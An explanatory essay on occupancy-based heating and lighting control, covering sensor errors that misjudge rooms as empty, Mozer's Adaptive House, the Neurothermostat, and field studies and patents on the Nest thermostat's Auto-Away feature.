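# Side effects of building controllers that act on inferred occupancy

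## How buildings decide that a room is empty

Occupancy-based control saves energy by adjusting a building's heating, cooling, ventilation or lighting according to whether, or how many, people appear to be present. *The Smart Thermostat* (Lu, Sookoor and colleagues, 2010) puts heating, cooling and ventilation at 43 percent of the energy that American homes use, and cites estimates that turning the equipment off while residents sleep or are out could save 20 to 30 percent of that energy. To do this, the system has to detect when residents are out, which is difficult.

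Suppose a woman sits down in an armchair to read on a winter evening. A motion sensor detects her as she crosses the room, but not when she turns a page every minute or two, because that movement is too small. The controller restarts a timer at every detection. After thirty minutes without one, it marks the room as empty, switches off the lamp and lets the temperature fall from 21 °C towards 16 °C. If she waves an arm, the lamp comes back on, but the room takes longer to warm up again.

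Nothing in this sequence malfunctions. The sensor's output is "no motion", which is close enough to true. The error occurs when the controller infers from this output that nobody is there. It then acts on that inference.

Engineers call the temperature that a controller tries to hold its setpoint, here 21 °C. A setback relaxes the setpoint to save energy while the space seems empty. The timeout is how long the sensor must detect nothing before the controller treats the space as empty. An override is when a person replaces the controller's decision with their own, such as by turning the thermostat back up. After an override, the space still takes time to warm up. In the house where Lu and colleagues measured the equipment, the most efficient stage of heating needed about 15 minutes per degree Fahrenheit, so recovery from a typical setback of 8 degrees would take about two hours. A faster electric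 heater was available, but it used much more energy.

### What the sensors register, and whom they miss

Most occupancy sensors in buildings are cheap passive infrared (PIR) sensors, which detect the changing heat of a moving body. *Research moves toward better occupancy sensors*, an LEDs Magazine review of 33 studies by two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that PIR sensors stopped detecting motionless people in every study that used them. The article distinguishes major motion, minor motion, hand motion, stillness and absence, but a PIR sensor gives the same output for the last two. PIR sensors can also miss moving people, because their range is short and, according to *Investigation of Audio Feature Application for CO2 Sensor-Based Occupancy Detection Enhancement* (2026), they lose sensitivity in hot rooms.

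A door switch is a magnetic contact that registers a door opening or closing. It gives the same signal for an arrival and a departure, so on its own it can't detect a person who stays behind when someone else leaves. A hotel key-card switch detects a card in a slot by the door. If two guests share one card and one of them leaves with it, the system treats the room as empty while the other is still inside.

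Phone location has a similar weakness, because it tracks a device. ARPA-E's *Saving Energy Nationwide in Structures with Occupancy Recognition (SENSOR) Program Overview*, a funding call from the US government's advanced energy research agency, ruled out any system that needs a phone. Such a system misses people whose phone is in another room, out of power or wrongly configured, as well as small children who have no phone.

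Carbon dioxide sensors measure the gas people breathe out, so they do not depend on movement. *Cross-Room CO2-Based Presence Detection for Occupancy Profiling* (Vanhaeverbeke, Deprost and colleagues, 2025) uses them partly because they detect people who are asleep or at rest. But the gas builds up slowly, so the sensor can miss a new arrival or a short visit. Open windows are a worse problem because they make the concentration fall as if people had left. *Investigation of Audio Feature Application for CO2 Sensor-Based Occupancy Detection Enhancement* describes algorithms that report false departures for this reason.

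People counters estimate how many people are in a room, which ventilation needs and a yes-or-no sensor cannot supply. Many count crossings at a doorway. Their errors can accumulate, since one missed entry leaves the total one short until something corrects it, and the count can then reach zero while someone is still in the room. Other counters look at the whole room. *PepDeTech* (Luder, Ndozi and Magno, 2026) tested several counting methods on identical frames from a laser ranging sensor in a meeting room with up to five people. A method that compared each frame with a stored image of the empty room undercounted by 0.20 persons on average. A method that looked only for movement undercounted by 1.92, because it stopped detecting people as soon as they settled. A better sensor therefore won't be enough to detect people sitting still if the software still equates presence with motion. *Fast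 and Robust Stationary Crowd Counting with Commodity WiFi* (2025) describes work that counts seated people from the way their fidgeting disturbs a WiFi signal.

### Two errors, and why accuracy hides them

A false vacancy occurs when the controller reads an occupied space as empty. The false negative rate is the share of occupied time in which this happens. A false presence occurs when the controller reads an empty space as occupied, and the false positive rate is the share of empty time in which this happens. The following example uses 100 invented hours in a home study, which its owner occupies for 20 of them.

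| | Read as occupied | Read as empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is there | 8 hours | 12 hours (false vacancy) | 20 hours |
| Nobody is there | 4 hours (false presence) | 76 hours | 80 hours |

The false positive rate is 4 hours out of 80, or 5 percent. The false negative rate is 12 hours out of 20, or 60 percent, so the system misses the owner for most of the time she spends in the room. Its overall accuracy is still 84 percent (8 + 76 = 84 hours out of 100) because the room is empty most of the time. A system that always answered "empty" would be 80 percent accurate. *Long-Term field testing of the accuracy and HVAC energy savings potential* found similar figures in a real Texas house, with 83.8 percent accuracy and a false negative rate of 47.4 percent.

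In a room that is usually occupied, high accuracy can hide the opposite error, reading the room as occupied when it is empty. Qaisar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Study on Surveillance Video-Based Indoor Occupancy Measurement for Occupant-Centric Control*, tested a camera-based detector on 20,722 video frames from a laboratory in Beijing, where people were in view about 86 percent of the time. The detector was right about occupancy in 81 percent of frames, but it read 2,201 of the 2,961 empty frames as occupied. Answering "occupied" every time would have been right in about 86 percent of frames. In *Generalizability of Learning-based Occupancy Detection in Residential Buildings (extended version)*, Farjadnia, Eshkofti and colleagues (2026) withheld carbon dioxide readings from one model, which then answered "occupied" almost every time. It never missed an occupant, and it was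 right 60 percent of the time because that was how often the Stockholm student apartment was occupied.

Lu and colleagues replayed sensor records from eight homes through a simple timer with timeouts from 5 to 120 minutes. Longer timeouts reduced or eliminated the cases in which the timer classed active residents as inactive, but they also led it to class an empty or sleeping house as active more often. An engineer who tuned the timer for accuracy alone would have chosen the five-minute setting, which had the best overall score, with 78 percent of events correct, but was also the most likely to miss active residents. Commercial thermostats of the time typically waited longer, often an hour.

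### Who pays for each error

False presence wastes energy that a meter records, so whoever gets the bill has a reason to investigate. False vacancy affects the person in the room, often without any instrument recording it. The controller logs no detections, a setback and lower consumption, exactly as it would if the room were empty. An override may reveal the error, but only if the person is awake, knows where the control is and has access to it.

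The harm from wrongly judging a room empty depends on the service. ARPA-E treated lighting failures as a passing annoyance, since the occupant notices at once and can turn the light back on. Heating failures take longer to correct because a building warms slowly. The occupant may never notice a ventilation failure, which the agency called an "invisible failure", because carbon dioxide and other pollutants build up in a room that feels normal.

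The agency wrote this asymmetry into its targets. It allowed a home system at most two perceptible false vacancies a year, with 95 percent confidence, but set no separate limit on false presence as long as the system still saved 30 percent of heating and cooling energy. For commercial buildings, it allowed at most four counts a year that fell more than 10 percent below the true number, and limited overcounts only through the energy target. The agency justified the strict limit in homes on commercial grounds, saying that uncomfortable people would not adopt the technology. Qaisar and colleagues also call missed occupancy the more critical error, but because it can leave people with too little heating, cooling or fresh air.

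Lu and colleagues measured residents' discomfort as "miss time", the minutes when someone is home and the temperature has not come within 1 °C of the setpoint. To calculate it, they worked out who was really at home by labelling the sensor data by hand and interviewing residents daily. In their simulations, the five-minute timer left residents with an average of 60 minutes of miss time a day, partly because a cold house took time to warm up after they returned. In four of the eight homes, where people were in for most of the day, the timer also used more energy than holding the temperature constant would have, because it relied on the fast, inefficient heater each time it reheated the house.

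### Fixed rules and controllers that learn

The woman reading in the armchair lost her heating because the controller used a fixed rule that treats a room as empty after thirty minutes without a detection. A person chose that number, and anyone who knows the rule can predict when it will fail. Many of the documented failures of occupancy-based control come from rules like this, which involve no machine learning.

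A learned controller infers occupancy with a model fitted to data. Lu and colleagues built one around a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating an unobserved state from signals that depend on it. Every five minutes, the model estimated whether the occupants were away, active or asleep, based on its previous estimate, the time of day, the number of sensor detections and the rooms they came from. Trained on days when the true states were known, it labelled 88 percent of events correctly, against 78 percent for the best timer, and made fewer errors in both directions. In simulation, the full system saved an average of 28 percent of heating and cooling energy, against 6.8 percent for the timer, while also reducing average miss time to 48 minutes.

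The model also relies on assumptions that are harder to spot than a timer setting. The researchers barred it from inferring sleep in the morning once it had detected a full night's sleep, so that a quiet house after waking would count as away. This rule raised accuracy, but it would count someone who gets up with a fever and goes back to bed as away.

Learned detectors can also fail when used in a new place. The three models that Farjadnia and colleagues trained in one apartment were right 82 to 84 percent of the time there. In another apartment in the same building, two of them fell to 71 percent, and the share of occupied time they missed rose from 12 to 17 percent for one and from 9 to 15 percent for the other. The building used PIR detectors to monitor presence, but the paper leaves unclear whether they also supplied the training labels. If they did, the labels may have counted motionless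 people as absent.

Products often mix the approaches. NEEA's *Northwest Smart Thermostat Research Study* (2025), from an energy-efficiency alliance in the north-western United States, defines a smart thermostat as one that combines occupancy sensing with control that adapts to user behaviour and weather. *Performance Evaluation of an Occupancy-Based HVAC Control System in an Office Building* (2023) describes a commercial system in a Washington office building that learned when to start the air handlers each morning but stopped them by a fixed rule. If a floor's occupant count was zero after a time of day that the operator had set, the system waited 15 minutes and shut the unit down for the rest of the day. When such a product leaves someone in the cold, the label "smart" doesn't identify which part was responsible.

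### Side effects, impact measures and defaults

Some controllers also optimize, meaning they search for the action that scores best on a stated objective. Lu and colleagues' system decided when to start warming an empty house by using the household's past arrival times to calculate the average energy cost of each possible start time, then choosing the time with the lowest average energy cost. The calculation did not include the minutes a resident spends in a cold house, which the researchers measured separately.

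Researchers in AI safety would call those minutes a side effect, meaning a change that the controller's objective does not count and that someone affected would object to. One remedy they have proposed is an impact measure, which adds a penalty to an agent's objective for changing the world, or what can still be done in it, more than a chosen baseline would. The baseline is often the course of events in which the agent does nothing. For a thermostat, it is not obvious whether doing nothing means leaving the heat on or off.

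A conservative default is what a controller does when its evidence is weak or its equipment fails, chosen to limit harm to anyone who may be present. For example, a thermostat might keep a bedroom warm after its motion sensor stops responding. In work on counting people, "conservative" can instead mean favouring lower counts. Qaisar and colleagues passed doubtful frames to a language model with the instruction to "prefer conservative lower counts under uncertainty". This guards against counting people who are not there, but in a building that acts on the count, it favours false vacancy, where an occupied room is treated as empty. A controller designed to protect a possible occupant would need the opposite instruction, to prefer higher counts when uncertain. In their test, the best version still missed fewer occupied frames than the detector alone, 1,073 against 1,685, so the instruction did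 no visible damage there.

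## The Adaptive House, which learned from its owner's corrections

In the 1990s Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, used his home near Boulder, a three-room schoolhouse from 1905, to test whether a house could program itself. According to Mozer's *The Neural Network House* (1998), a 1992 renovation added nearly five miles of low-voltage wiring to carry sensor data. More than 75 sensors measured conditions including temperature, light, sound and motion. The control system, called ACHE (Adaptive Control of Home Environments), ran the furnace, the water heater, two electric space heaters, six ceiling fans and 22 banks of lights, each with 16 levels of brightness.

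Home automation already existed, but someone had to program it or remember to operate it. In *The Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues quote a 1997 newspaper interview with a family who turned their water heater off during the day to save electricity. If they forgot to activate the system's "home mode" when they came in from work, they had no hot water for a bath. This was a false vacancy, though no sensor was involved, and Mozer hoped to avoid it by having the house learn its residents' habits.

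Residents used ordinary light switches and a digital thermostat in each room. If Mozer turned up a lamp that ACHE had set too low, ACHE recorded a mistake of its own. Those corrections were its only evidence of what light he wanted.

### Tracking people from room to room

Even when a room showed no motion, ACHE's occupancy model kept it marked as occupied until a motion detector picked up someone in an adjacent room that had been empty. The model then waited 10 seconds before marking the first room as empty if one person was at home, or 600 seconds if there were several.

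This rule keeps the lamp on all evening for the woman reading alone in her armchair, because nobody moves in the next room. It works less well if she has company. If her husband goes to the kitchen, the detector there registers him and the ten-minute wait begins. If she then makes no movement large enough to detect, the model marks her room as empty while she is still in it. The longer wait reduces this risk but does not remove it.

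A second component predicted where people were about to go. The lighting equipment was slow to respond, so a lamp that ACHE switched on when someone entered a room would come on late. In *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues describe a neural network that ran four times a second and estimated, for each of eight zones, the probability that someone would enter within two seconds. Its 107 inputs included recent motion, door positions, sound levels and the time of day.

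The network learned from entries it had failed to predict and from predicted entries that never happened. After an unpredicted entry, the sensor readings from the preceding two seconds became new training examples. The occupancy model supplied the labels, so the network could learn to predict only the entries that model recorded. A person the model had lost track of would also be missing from the training data.

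### Learning from a light switch

ACHE had two goals that conflict: to give residents the light they wanted and to save energy. Mozer put both in dollars. The controller aimed to minimize the long-run average of

d(x) + e(u)

where d(x) is the cost of discomfort in situation x and e(u) is the cost of the energy that decision u uses. Electricity cost $0.072 per kilowatt-hour. Discomfort cost $0.01 for each device that a resident adjusted by hand.

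To find cheap decisions, the lighting controller used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and records what they cost. For every situation x and action u, the program stores a number Q(x, u), its estimate of the total cost that will follow if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each decision it revises the estimate:

new Q(x, u) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, u) + α × [c + λ × lowest Q in the next situation]

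Here c is the cost the decision just incurred. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor λ sets how much future costs count.

ACHE made a decision only when something notable happened, such as a person entering a zone or the daylight changing, and attributed the costs that arose before the next such event to that decision. If it had made a decision every fifth of a second, it would have been hard to identify which of thousands of decisions had annoyed someone.

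ACHE started with the assumption that nobody had any preference about light, so it left the lamp off to save electricity. An invented example has a 100-watt lamp, half-hour visits, a learning rate of one half and, for simplicity, only four lamp settings.

| Setting | Electricity for half an hour |
|---|---|
| Off | 0 cents |
| Quarter power | 0.09 cents |
| Half power | 0.18 cents |
| Full power | 0.36 cents |

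On the first visit the lamp stays off and the resident turns it on. That correction costs 1 cent, so the estimated cost of "off" rises from 0 to at least 0.5 cents. Quarter power now has the lowest estimated cost. On the second visit the resident turns the lamp up, and the estimate for quarter power also rises above 0.5 cents. On the third visit ACHE picks half power, and the resident leaves it alone. Mozer reported that training took three or four visits and that ACHE found the lowest intensity a resident would accept. That intensity may be dimmer than the one the resident would have chosen.

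### What a correction is worth

The prices determine how much inconvenience ACHE will cause to save electricity. A 100-watt lamp uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs 0.72 cents, and one correction costs 1 cent. The lamp's electricity therefore costs more than a correction once the occupied period exceeds 1 ÷ 0.72 = 1.39 hours, or about 83 minutes. Four such lamps on one control reach that point in about 21 minutes.

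Whether this leaves people in the dark depends on how ACHE accounts for the electricity used after a correction. Suppose someone spends three hours in the room, during which the lamp would use 2.16 cents of electricity. If ACHE counts only the correction as a cost of "off", then "off" costs 1 cent and "on" costs 2.16, so the controller would save money by leaving the room dark every evening and letting the resident turn on the lamp. If it also counts the electricity used after the correction, "off" costs 3.16 cents, and switching the lamp on is cheaper however long the person stays.

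Mozer wrote that after a first override, ACHE learns that the discomfort cost of leaving the light off is higher than the energy cost of turning it on. This compares only the correction with the electricity, which fits the first way of accounting. But the passage describes a single training visit and gives no rule for assigning costs, so it can't establish that ACHE had this flaw. Anyone who copies the design should count the electricity used after the override as a cost.

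Mozer explored two ways to set the exchange rate between discomfort and money. One estimated how much work a resident would lose through discomfort. The other adjusted the rate over several months according to how much residents were willing to pay for gas and electricity. The second method assumes that the person who pays the bill is also the one sitting in the dim room, which may not be true in a family or a rented flat.

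### When nobody objects

Ordinary Q-learning explores by occasionally taking a random action. ACHE explored only by trying the next cheaper setting, which it did in 5 percent of decisions. Mozer called this "testing" the inhabitant. If nobody objected, the estimated cost of that setting fell, and eventually the dimmer light became the normal choice.

Over 8,000 events with one decision at each, this policy would produce about 400 tests. An unwelcome test counts in favour of dimmer light unless the resident goes to the switch and turns the light back up.

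These prices determine how often a resident must object to get full power. In the earlier example of half-hour visits, half power saves 0.18 cents per visit and each correction costs 1 cent, so dimming is cheaper on average if she corrects it on less than 18 percent of visits. If ACHE also charges for the extra electricity used after each correction, the threshold is about 15 percent. A resident who turned the lamp up on one visit in eight would therefore still get half power, even if she disliked the light on all the other visits.

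ACHE would treat someone who never objected as satisfied in every situation. It would assign that person a discomfort cost of zero, so the cheapest setting would be to leave the lights off. That person could be a toddler, a guest who doesn't know where the switches are, or someone with an injured hip for whom crossing the room is worse than reading in poor light. Mozer was healthy and had designed the system, so his silence probably was decent evidence that he was content. Silence is weaker evidence when objecting is harder, and ACHE did not measure how hard it was.

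Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014), in *From Today's Augmented Houses to Tomorrow's Smart Homes*, point out that people who live together often have different values, needs and roles, such as parents who want to save energy and children who want comfort. ACHE's published list of sensors includes nothing that identifies who pressed a switch. If one person always makes the corrections, the house learns that person's preferences and applies them to everyone.

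Later work still assumed that people give feedback only when they are unhappy. Dalamagkidis and colleagues (2007), for example, modelled user feedback for a reinforcement-learning controller as an occasional discomfort signal. But their objective also separately penalized thermal discomfort and poor indoor air, so a room can count as uncomfortable even if the person in it never complains.

### Heating: discomfort without a complaint

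Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier took a similar approach to heating in *The Neurothermostat* (1997). They calculated a resident's "misery" from the gap between the room temperature and the setpoint, so the system didn't depend on complaints. The first degree of deviation carried no cost, and beyond that the cost rose with the square of the gap. They converted misery to dollars by taking the hours of work a person would lose in a day spent 5 °C too cold and multiplying by an hourly salary of $28.

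At the lower of the two weightings, one lost hour, ten minutes at 17.5 °C instead of 22.5 °C cost about 12 cents in misery, almost the same as running the furnace for ten minutes. Because an empty house had zero misery at any temperature, the controller multiplied misery by the probability that someone was home. With a 10 percent chance of occupancy, the same ten minutes counted for just over 1 cent. The formula therefore gives full weight to a silent resident's discomfort only if the controller has not already concluded that the resident is out.

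The researchers compared this controller with three simpler policies in simulation, using eight months of occupancy data from the house, which then had one resident. The figures below combine the cost of energy with the calculated cost of discomfort.

| Heating policy | Daily cost, one hour of work lost | Daily cost, three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
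| 22.5 °C when occupied, 18 °C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Setback timed to usual departures and returns | $8.12 | $9.74 |

Prediction reduced the combined cost by 14 percent compared with constant heating at the lower weighting, and by 10 percent at the higher one. At the higher weighting, both simple setback policies did worse than leaving the heat on all day. These results are good evidence that a learning controller can serve a resident better than a crude rule, and they agree with what Lu and colleagues later found for timers.

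The test also favored the controller. The simulated house matched the controller's thermal model exactly, and it was always 0 °C outside. The record of when the resident was home came from motion detectors and the outside doors, so any hour when he was home but recorded as away added nothing to the misery total. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using daily interviews.

### Two assumptions about consequences

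For the lighting controller, Mozer and colleagues explicitly assumed that decisions have no long-term consequences, because a later decision completely undoes the effect of an earlier one. Mozer also assumed that the lighting did not affect what people did. If both assumptions hold, the controller's choice of setting does not change the next situation. The future term in the Q-learning formula is then equal for every action, so the controller only has to compare immediate costs. This makes learning much faster and helps explain how a few visits could be enough.

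The first assumption is nearly true of the lamp itself, because a lamp that is off can be turned on a moment later. But a person who falls on dark stairs in the meantime is still injured when the light returns.

Heating takes longer to reverse than lighting. In the thermal model from *The Neurothermostat*, the house cools from 22.5 °C to about 19 °C in an hour when it is freezing outside and the furnace is off. With the furnace running continuously, it takes about 46 minutes to recover. The researchers knew this and gave the heating controller a two-hour planning horizon to account for delayed effects. They relied on actions being reversible only where they thought that was the case. A designer who used the lighting method for a heating system would lose that safeguard.

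The second assumption is harder to defend. Someone who finds the study too dim may go and read in the kitchen. The lamp then uses no power and the controller receives no correction, so the dim setting scores well because it drove the person out.

Mozer reported that he had begun to regularize his daily schedule to suit the house, and the group's talk lists "mutual adaptation" among the project's lessons. A more regular resident is easier to predict, so the house would seem to perform better even though Mozer had taken on part of the work. The cost function did not count that work, such as cutting an evening short to keep to a timetable. Mozer may well have enjoyed the arrangement, as people adjust to their homes all the time. He could choose to go along with it because he understood what the house was predicting, whereas a visitor or a child would adapt without knowing why.

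### How well it worked

Mozer published 24 days of lighting results from the working house, covering only the hours from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. Energy costs fell fairly steadily. Discomfort costs fluctuated, at least partly because a programming error assigned some of them to the wrong events. This was a serious fault because the system learned almost everything from corrections, and a cost assigned to the wrong event teaches the controller to change a setting that nobody disliked. The group fixed the error partway through and let training continue, after which both costs settled at low levels.

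A later talk by Mozer and colleagues presents a longer run of about three months and more than 8,000 events. Neither run included a period with ordinary switches for comparison, so the results can show that ACHE improved on its early performance, but not how much electricity it saved or whether residents were better off than before. Mozer and colleagues asked whether a simple rule-based system would "do 99% of the job". The heating simulation provides partial evidence in favour of learning, but the lighting results don't settle the question.

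Mozer concluded that ACHE, even as a prototype, was "on balance a win", and he thought that living with it every day had been critical to evaluating it. Daily use exposed problems that a laboratory demonstration would have missed, but it also made the system's designer its main judge. Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) continued this practice in *LightLearn*, testing a reinforcement-learning lighting controller in their own offices.

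More recently, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) tested both methods for home heating and cooling against the existing controller. Reinforcement learning saved 22 percent of energy, and model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building much as the Neurothermostat did, saved 20 percent. Reinforcement learning caused somewhat more discomfort, and model predictive control performed better once the researchers adjusted for comfort. They also found it difficult to start a learning controller safely. ACHE could begin by assuming that nobody wanted light because a resident could correct the mistake by walking to the switch, but a heating controller that began by assuming nobody wanted warmth would leave its first residents cold for much longer than that walk took.

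In the CU Connections interview *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, Mozer said his system had worked "a lot better" than the Nest, the learning thermostat that reached the market years later. He kept the house running until a lightning storm destroyed most of its electronics.

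## The Nest thermostat and the people it took to be out

The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning, according to *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013). Most of the learning happened in Auto-Schedule, a feature that built a weekly timetable from the temperatures people set by hand, much as ACHE learned from how its owner used the light switches.

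A separate feature, Auto-Away, handled absences using a motion sensor in the wall unit, which detected people moving within its range. After about two hours without a detection, the thermostat suspended the schedule and let the house drift to an "away" temperature. Owners could choose that temperature within limits, which a Nest support article gives as 40 to 70°F for heating and 76 to 90°F for cooling. The next detection ended Auto-Away. Owners could also set Away by hand, and it then stayed on regardless of what the sensor detected, so a neighbour who came in to walk the dog would not restart the furnace.

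Two hours is a cautious timeout, as long as any that Lu and colleagues tried. But they had sensors in several rooms, while a Nest had only one, on a wall. How strongly two hours without detected motion suggests that nobody is home also depends on the household. Nest Labs assumed in its *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) that 75 percent of households had no long, regular absence in the middle of the day. Its examples were retired couples, families with young children and people who work at home.

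As an invented example, suppose the sensor detects no one for two hours on every afternoon when the house is empty, and on 10 percent of afternoons when someone is in. A retired couple are at home on 80 afternoons out of 100. Auto-Away would start on 8 of those and on the 20 empty ones, so 29 percent of its setbacks would happen while someone was at home. For a working couple who are at home on 10 afternoons out of 100, it would start on 1 of those and on the 90 empty ones, so the share would be about 1 percent. The same sensor and wait can therefore suit one house and not another.

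### Nineteen households

Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman, at the University of Michigan, interviewed 23 people in 19 Nest households between February and September 2012. Ten of the households also kept a three-week diary of when people came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Each week they sent screenshots of the Nest's schedule and its record of when the heating or cooling had run, so the researchers could check the diaries against what the equipment had done.

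The sample was narrow. In 18 of the 19 households, the person in charge of the thermostat was a man, and the participants were mostly affluent and technically skilled. The researchers found some of them through their public posts about the Nest. In 15 households they spoke only to the person in charge, so they heard little from people who lived with a Nest that someone else had chosen. The study can show how Auto-Away went wrong but not how often. Yet many of these owners could not work out what their thermostat was doing, even though they were better equipped to do so than most.

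Most users were happy with the Nest overall. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of adjusting it, and she now changed the temperature from her phone. Users complained mainly about the Nest's automatic features.

One participant, a software developer who lived alone in Arizona, was working at home when he noticed the room getting warmer. At 2:10 p.m. he checked the thermostat and found that Auto-Away had come on and the temperature had reached about 80°F (27°C). He set the temperature back to 73°F and switched Auto-Away off, but for the next six hours he walked past the thermostat once an hour because he was not sure that switching it off would be enough. Unlike Mozer, who had adapted to a house he had programmed himself, he had to guess how the system would behave.

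A software designer in California had a Nest that got stuck in Away mode. He told the researchers that it "doesn't tell you what it is doing". He had been pleased with the thermostat in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it, partly because of Auto-Schedule. When he turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter's visit, Auto-Schedule made the change a daily routine.

### How one error led to the opposite one

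A week after the man in Arizona switched Auto-Away off, he found that his air conditioner had run all day while he was out, because without the feature the thermostat ran as if the house were always occupied. He regretted the decision but left Auto-Away off. It had once wrongly inferred that he was out, which left him uncomfortable for an afternoon, and he expected it to make the same mistake again.

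Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, in *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014), returned to him after 13 months. By then he set Away by hand when he left, but the away temperature was still 80°F. His own schedule let the house reach 85°F on an ordinary day, so pressing "Away" before a weekend trip made the air conditioner run more than if he had done nothing. He thought the 80°F setting had been there since he installed the thermostat. If so, it probably also explains why his room had warmed to about 80°F, too hot for him, on the day he was working at his desk.

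An optometrist in Texas had both errors without switching anything off. In the first weeks, Auto-Away came on while he and his wife were at home, and they pressed the thermostat to cancel it. Later it rarely came on when they were out. He suspected that they had taught it to stop by cancelling it too often, but months afterwards he concluded that the thermostat was badly placed to detect movement.

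In four of the ten diary households, the researchers found occasions when Auto-Away failed to start while people were out. One woman discovered during the hottest week of the summer that it had not worked for several days, and she replaced it with a fixed schedule. Yang and Newman don't say how many households had the opposite problem, with Auto-Away starting while someone was home, though several participants reported it. The researchers could find wasted cooling by checking a diary against the Nest's energy record, but they learned of discomfort only if someone mentioned it.

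Many participants could not tell whether the Nest was saving them energy. Studies of utility bills have since estimated its average savings. Nest Labs (2015) summarized three of them, two conducted independently, which found savings of about 10 to 12 percent of heating energy and 15 percent of cooling energy. Google Nest's *Nest thermostat Energy Savings* (2025) bases the company's current claim on eight independent studies of this kind. This is good evidence that the thermostat reduces bills on average, but the savings include any energy saved by withholding heating or cooling from people who were at home.

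### Three proposals, and what happened a year later

Yang and Newman argued that more sensors would not solve the problem, because some of what matters is in people's plans and intentions. They made three proposals.

Exception flagging would let a resident mark an unusual adjustment, such as extra cooling for a visiting daughter, so that the thermostat does not learn from it. The researchers acknowledged that people may not recognize an exception when they make it, and that it was unclear when to ask them afterwards. The proposal suits Auto-Schedule better than Auto-Away, because a man sitting still at his desk has made no adjustment to flag.

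Incidental intelligibility means explaining the system in small pieces, during tasks that people are already doing. Yang and Newman observed that owners wanted to understand the Nest only when something had gone wrong. When the man in Arizona turned the thermostat down from 80°F to 73°F, for example, the display could have shown that the sensor had detected nobody since noon. He would have known that the sensor could not detect him at his desk, and might have moved the desk or the sensor instead of walking past the sensor every hour.

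Constrained engagement means asking people for occasional, thoughtful input without demanding constant attention. For example, a resident may know that five guests are coming to dinner in an hour, which a thermostat cannot detect. Yang and Newman thought the Nest "got it mostly right" because its attractive design and energy record encouraged owners to check on it.

The follow-up study weakens that judgement. Yang and colleagues interviewed 15 people from nine of the households, 12 to 21 months after installation. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule or the energy record. In four of the nine households, people were surprised to learn what their thermostat had been doing, and might never have found out if the researchers had not asked them to look. One man trusted it partly because "it lights up when you put your hand near it", though that had no bearing on whether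 it could detect someone on the sofa.

Nest Labs' *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes trials before the 2011 launch in which the company turned the heating down to temperatures that users had never chosen. Users disliked this, and fighting the schedule led them to use more energy than before. Nest therefore decided that Auto-Schedule should never pick a temperature the customer had not selected. (ThermoCoach, a later research system, went further and only suggested schedules.) Auto-Away did not follow Auto-Schedule's rule, since by his own account the man in Arizona had never chosen 80°F.

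The 2014 redesign also treated a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction, as ACHE had done with silent residents. Nest had better evidence for this assumption than Mozer did. In a six-week trial, the company told all participants that they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. Those with the new version adjusted the temperature 8 percent less often and edited their schedules 31 percent less often. Because both groups thought they had something new, fading interest is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the trial tested schedule learning and did not show how often Auto-Away misjudged people.

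### A thermostat that tests its own position

One cause of false vacancy is a thermostat that hangs where few people pass. Fisher and Matsuoka (2014), in *Smart-home device that self-qualifies for away-state functionality*, patented a remedy for Nest. The patent cites both Mozer's house and the study by Lu and colleagues. In the version that the inventors preferred, the procedure runs as follows:

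1. For seven days after installation or a reset, the away feature stays off.
2. The thermostat divides this time into five-minute slots and marks each slot in which its sensor detects someone.
3. It can ignore detections that coincide with someone handling the thermostat. Even a thermostat in a closet will detect the person who comes to adjust it.
4. At the end of the trial, it calculates the share of slots with a detection and compares it with a pass mark, for example 3.5 percent.
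5. If the share is high enough, the thermostat enables the away feature. If not, the feature stays off and the trial starts again.

A week contains 2,016 five-minute slots, so a pass mark of 3.5 percent requires 71 of them, or about ten a day. Once enabled, the feature acts only after a long period without any detection. Fisher and Matsuoka suggested 90 to 180 minutes, which they thought would cover quiet reading, short naps and work in the yard. The example away temperatures were 62°F in winter and 84°F in summer.

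The conservative default is to leave Auto-Away off until there is evidence that the thermostat's sensor detects people. This keeps the house comfortable but uses more energy. Auto-Away should therefore stay off when the thermostat is in a closet, in an unused room or behind a large plant. The default also spares the owner a decision during setup that few people could make well.

It does not protect someone who sits still. The trial measures how often the sensor detects anyone over a whole week, which is roughly

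share of time someone is home × share of that time in which the sensor detects them

A false vacancy depends instead on the longest stretch without a detection while someone is at home. In a family whose thermostat hangs in the hallway, people might walk past it often enough at breakfast and bedtime to fill 20 slots a day, which is 7 percent and twice the pass mark. On a weekday afternoon, a grandmother reads in the living room from one o'clock to four. The sensor detects nobody, and with a two-hour wait the setback begins at three. The thermostat passed its test because of the rest of the family, but the setback affects the grandmother for her last hour of reading.

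The trial also has no record of who was really at home, so a well-placed sensor in a house whose owners spent the week on holiday gives the same result as a badly placed one. Treating the well-placed sensor as badly placed is fairly harmless, because the heating stays on and a later trial can correct the mistake.

### What Nest sold

A support article from Nest shows that a form of self-qualification did ship, which the patent alone could not establish. According to the article, which is undated but uses figures from spring 2013, the thermostat took a few days after installation to determine whether it could sense enough activity to tell when people were home. Of the thermostats connected to Wi-Fi, 93 percent had enough "sensor confidence" to activate Auto-Away. The article does not confirm the seven days or the 3.5 percent.

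Nest used this result to tell customers that Auto-Away "works in 90% of homes". The figure shows only that the sensor in those homes detected enough movement for the feature to switch on. It doesn't measure how often Auto-Away was right once it was on, so the thermostat of the man in Arizona would have counted as a success.

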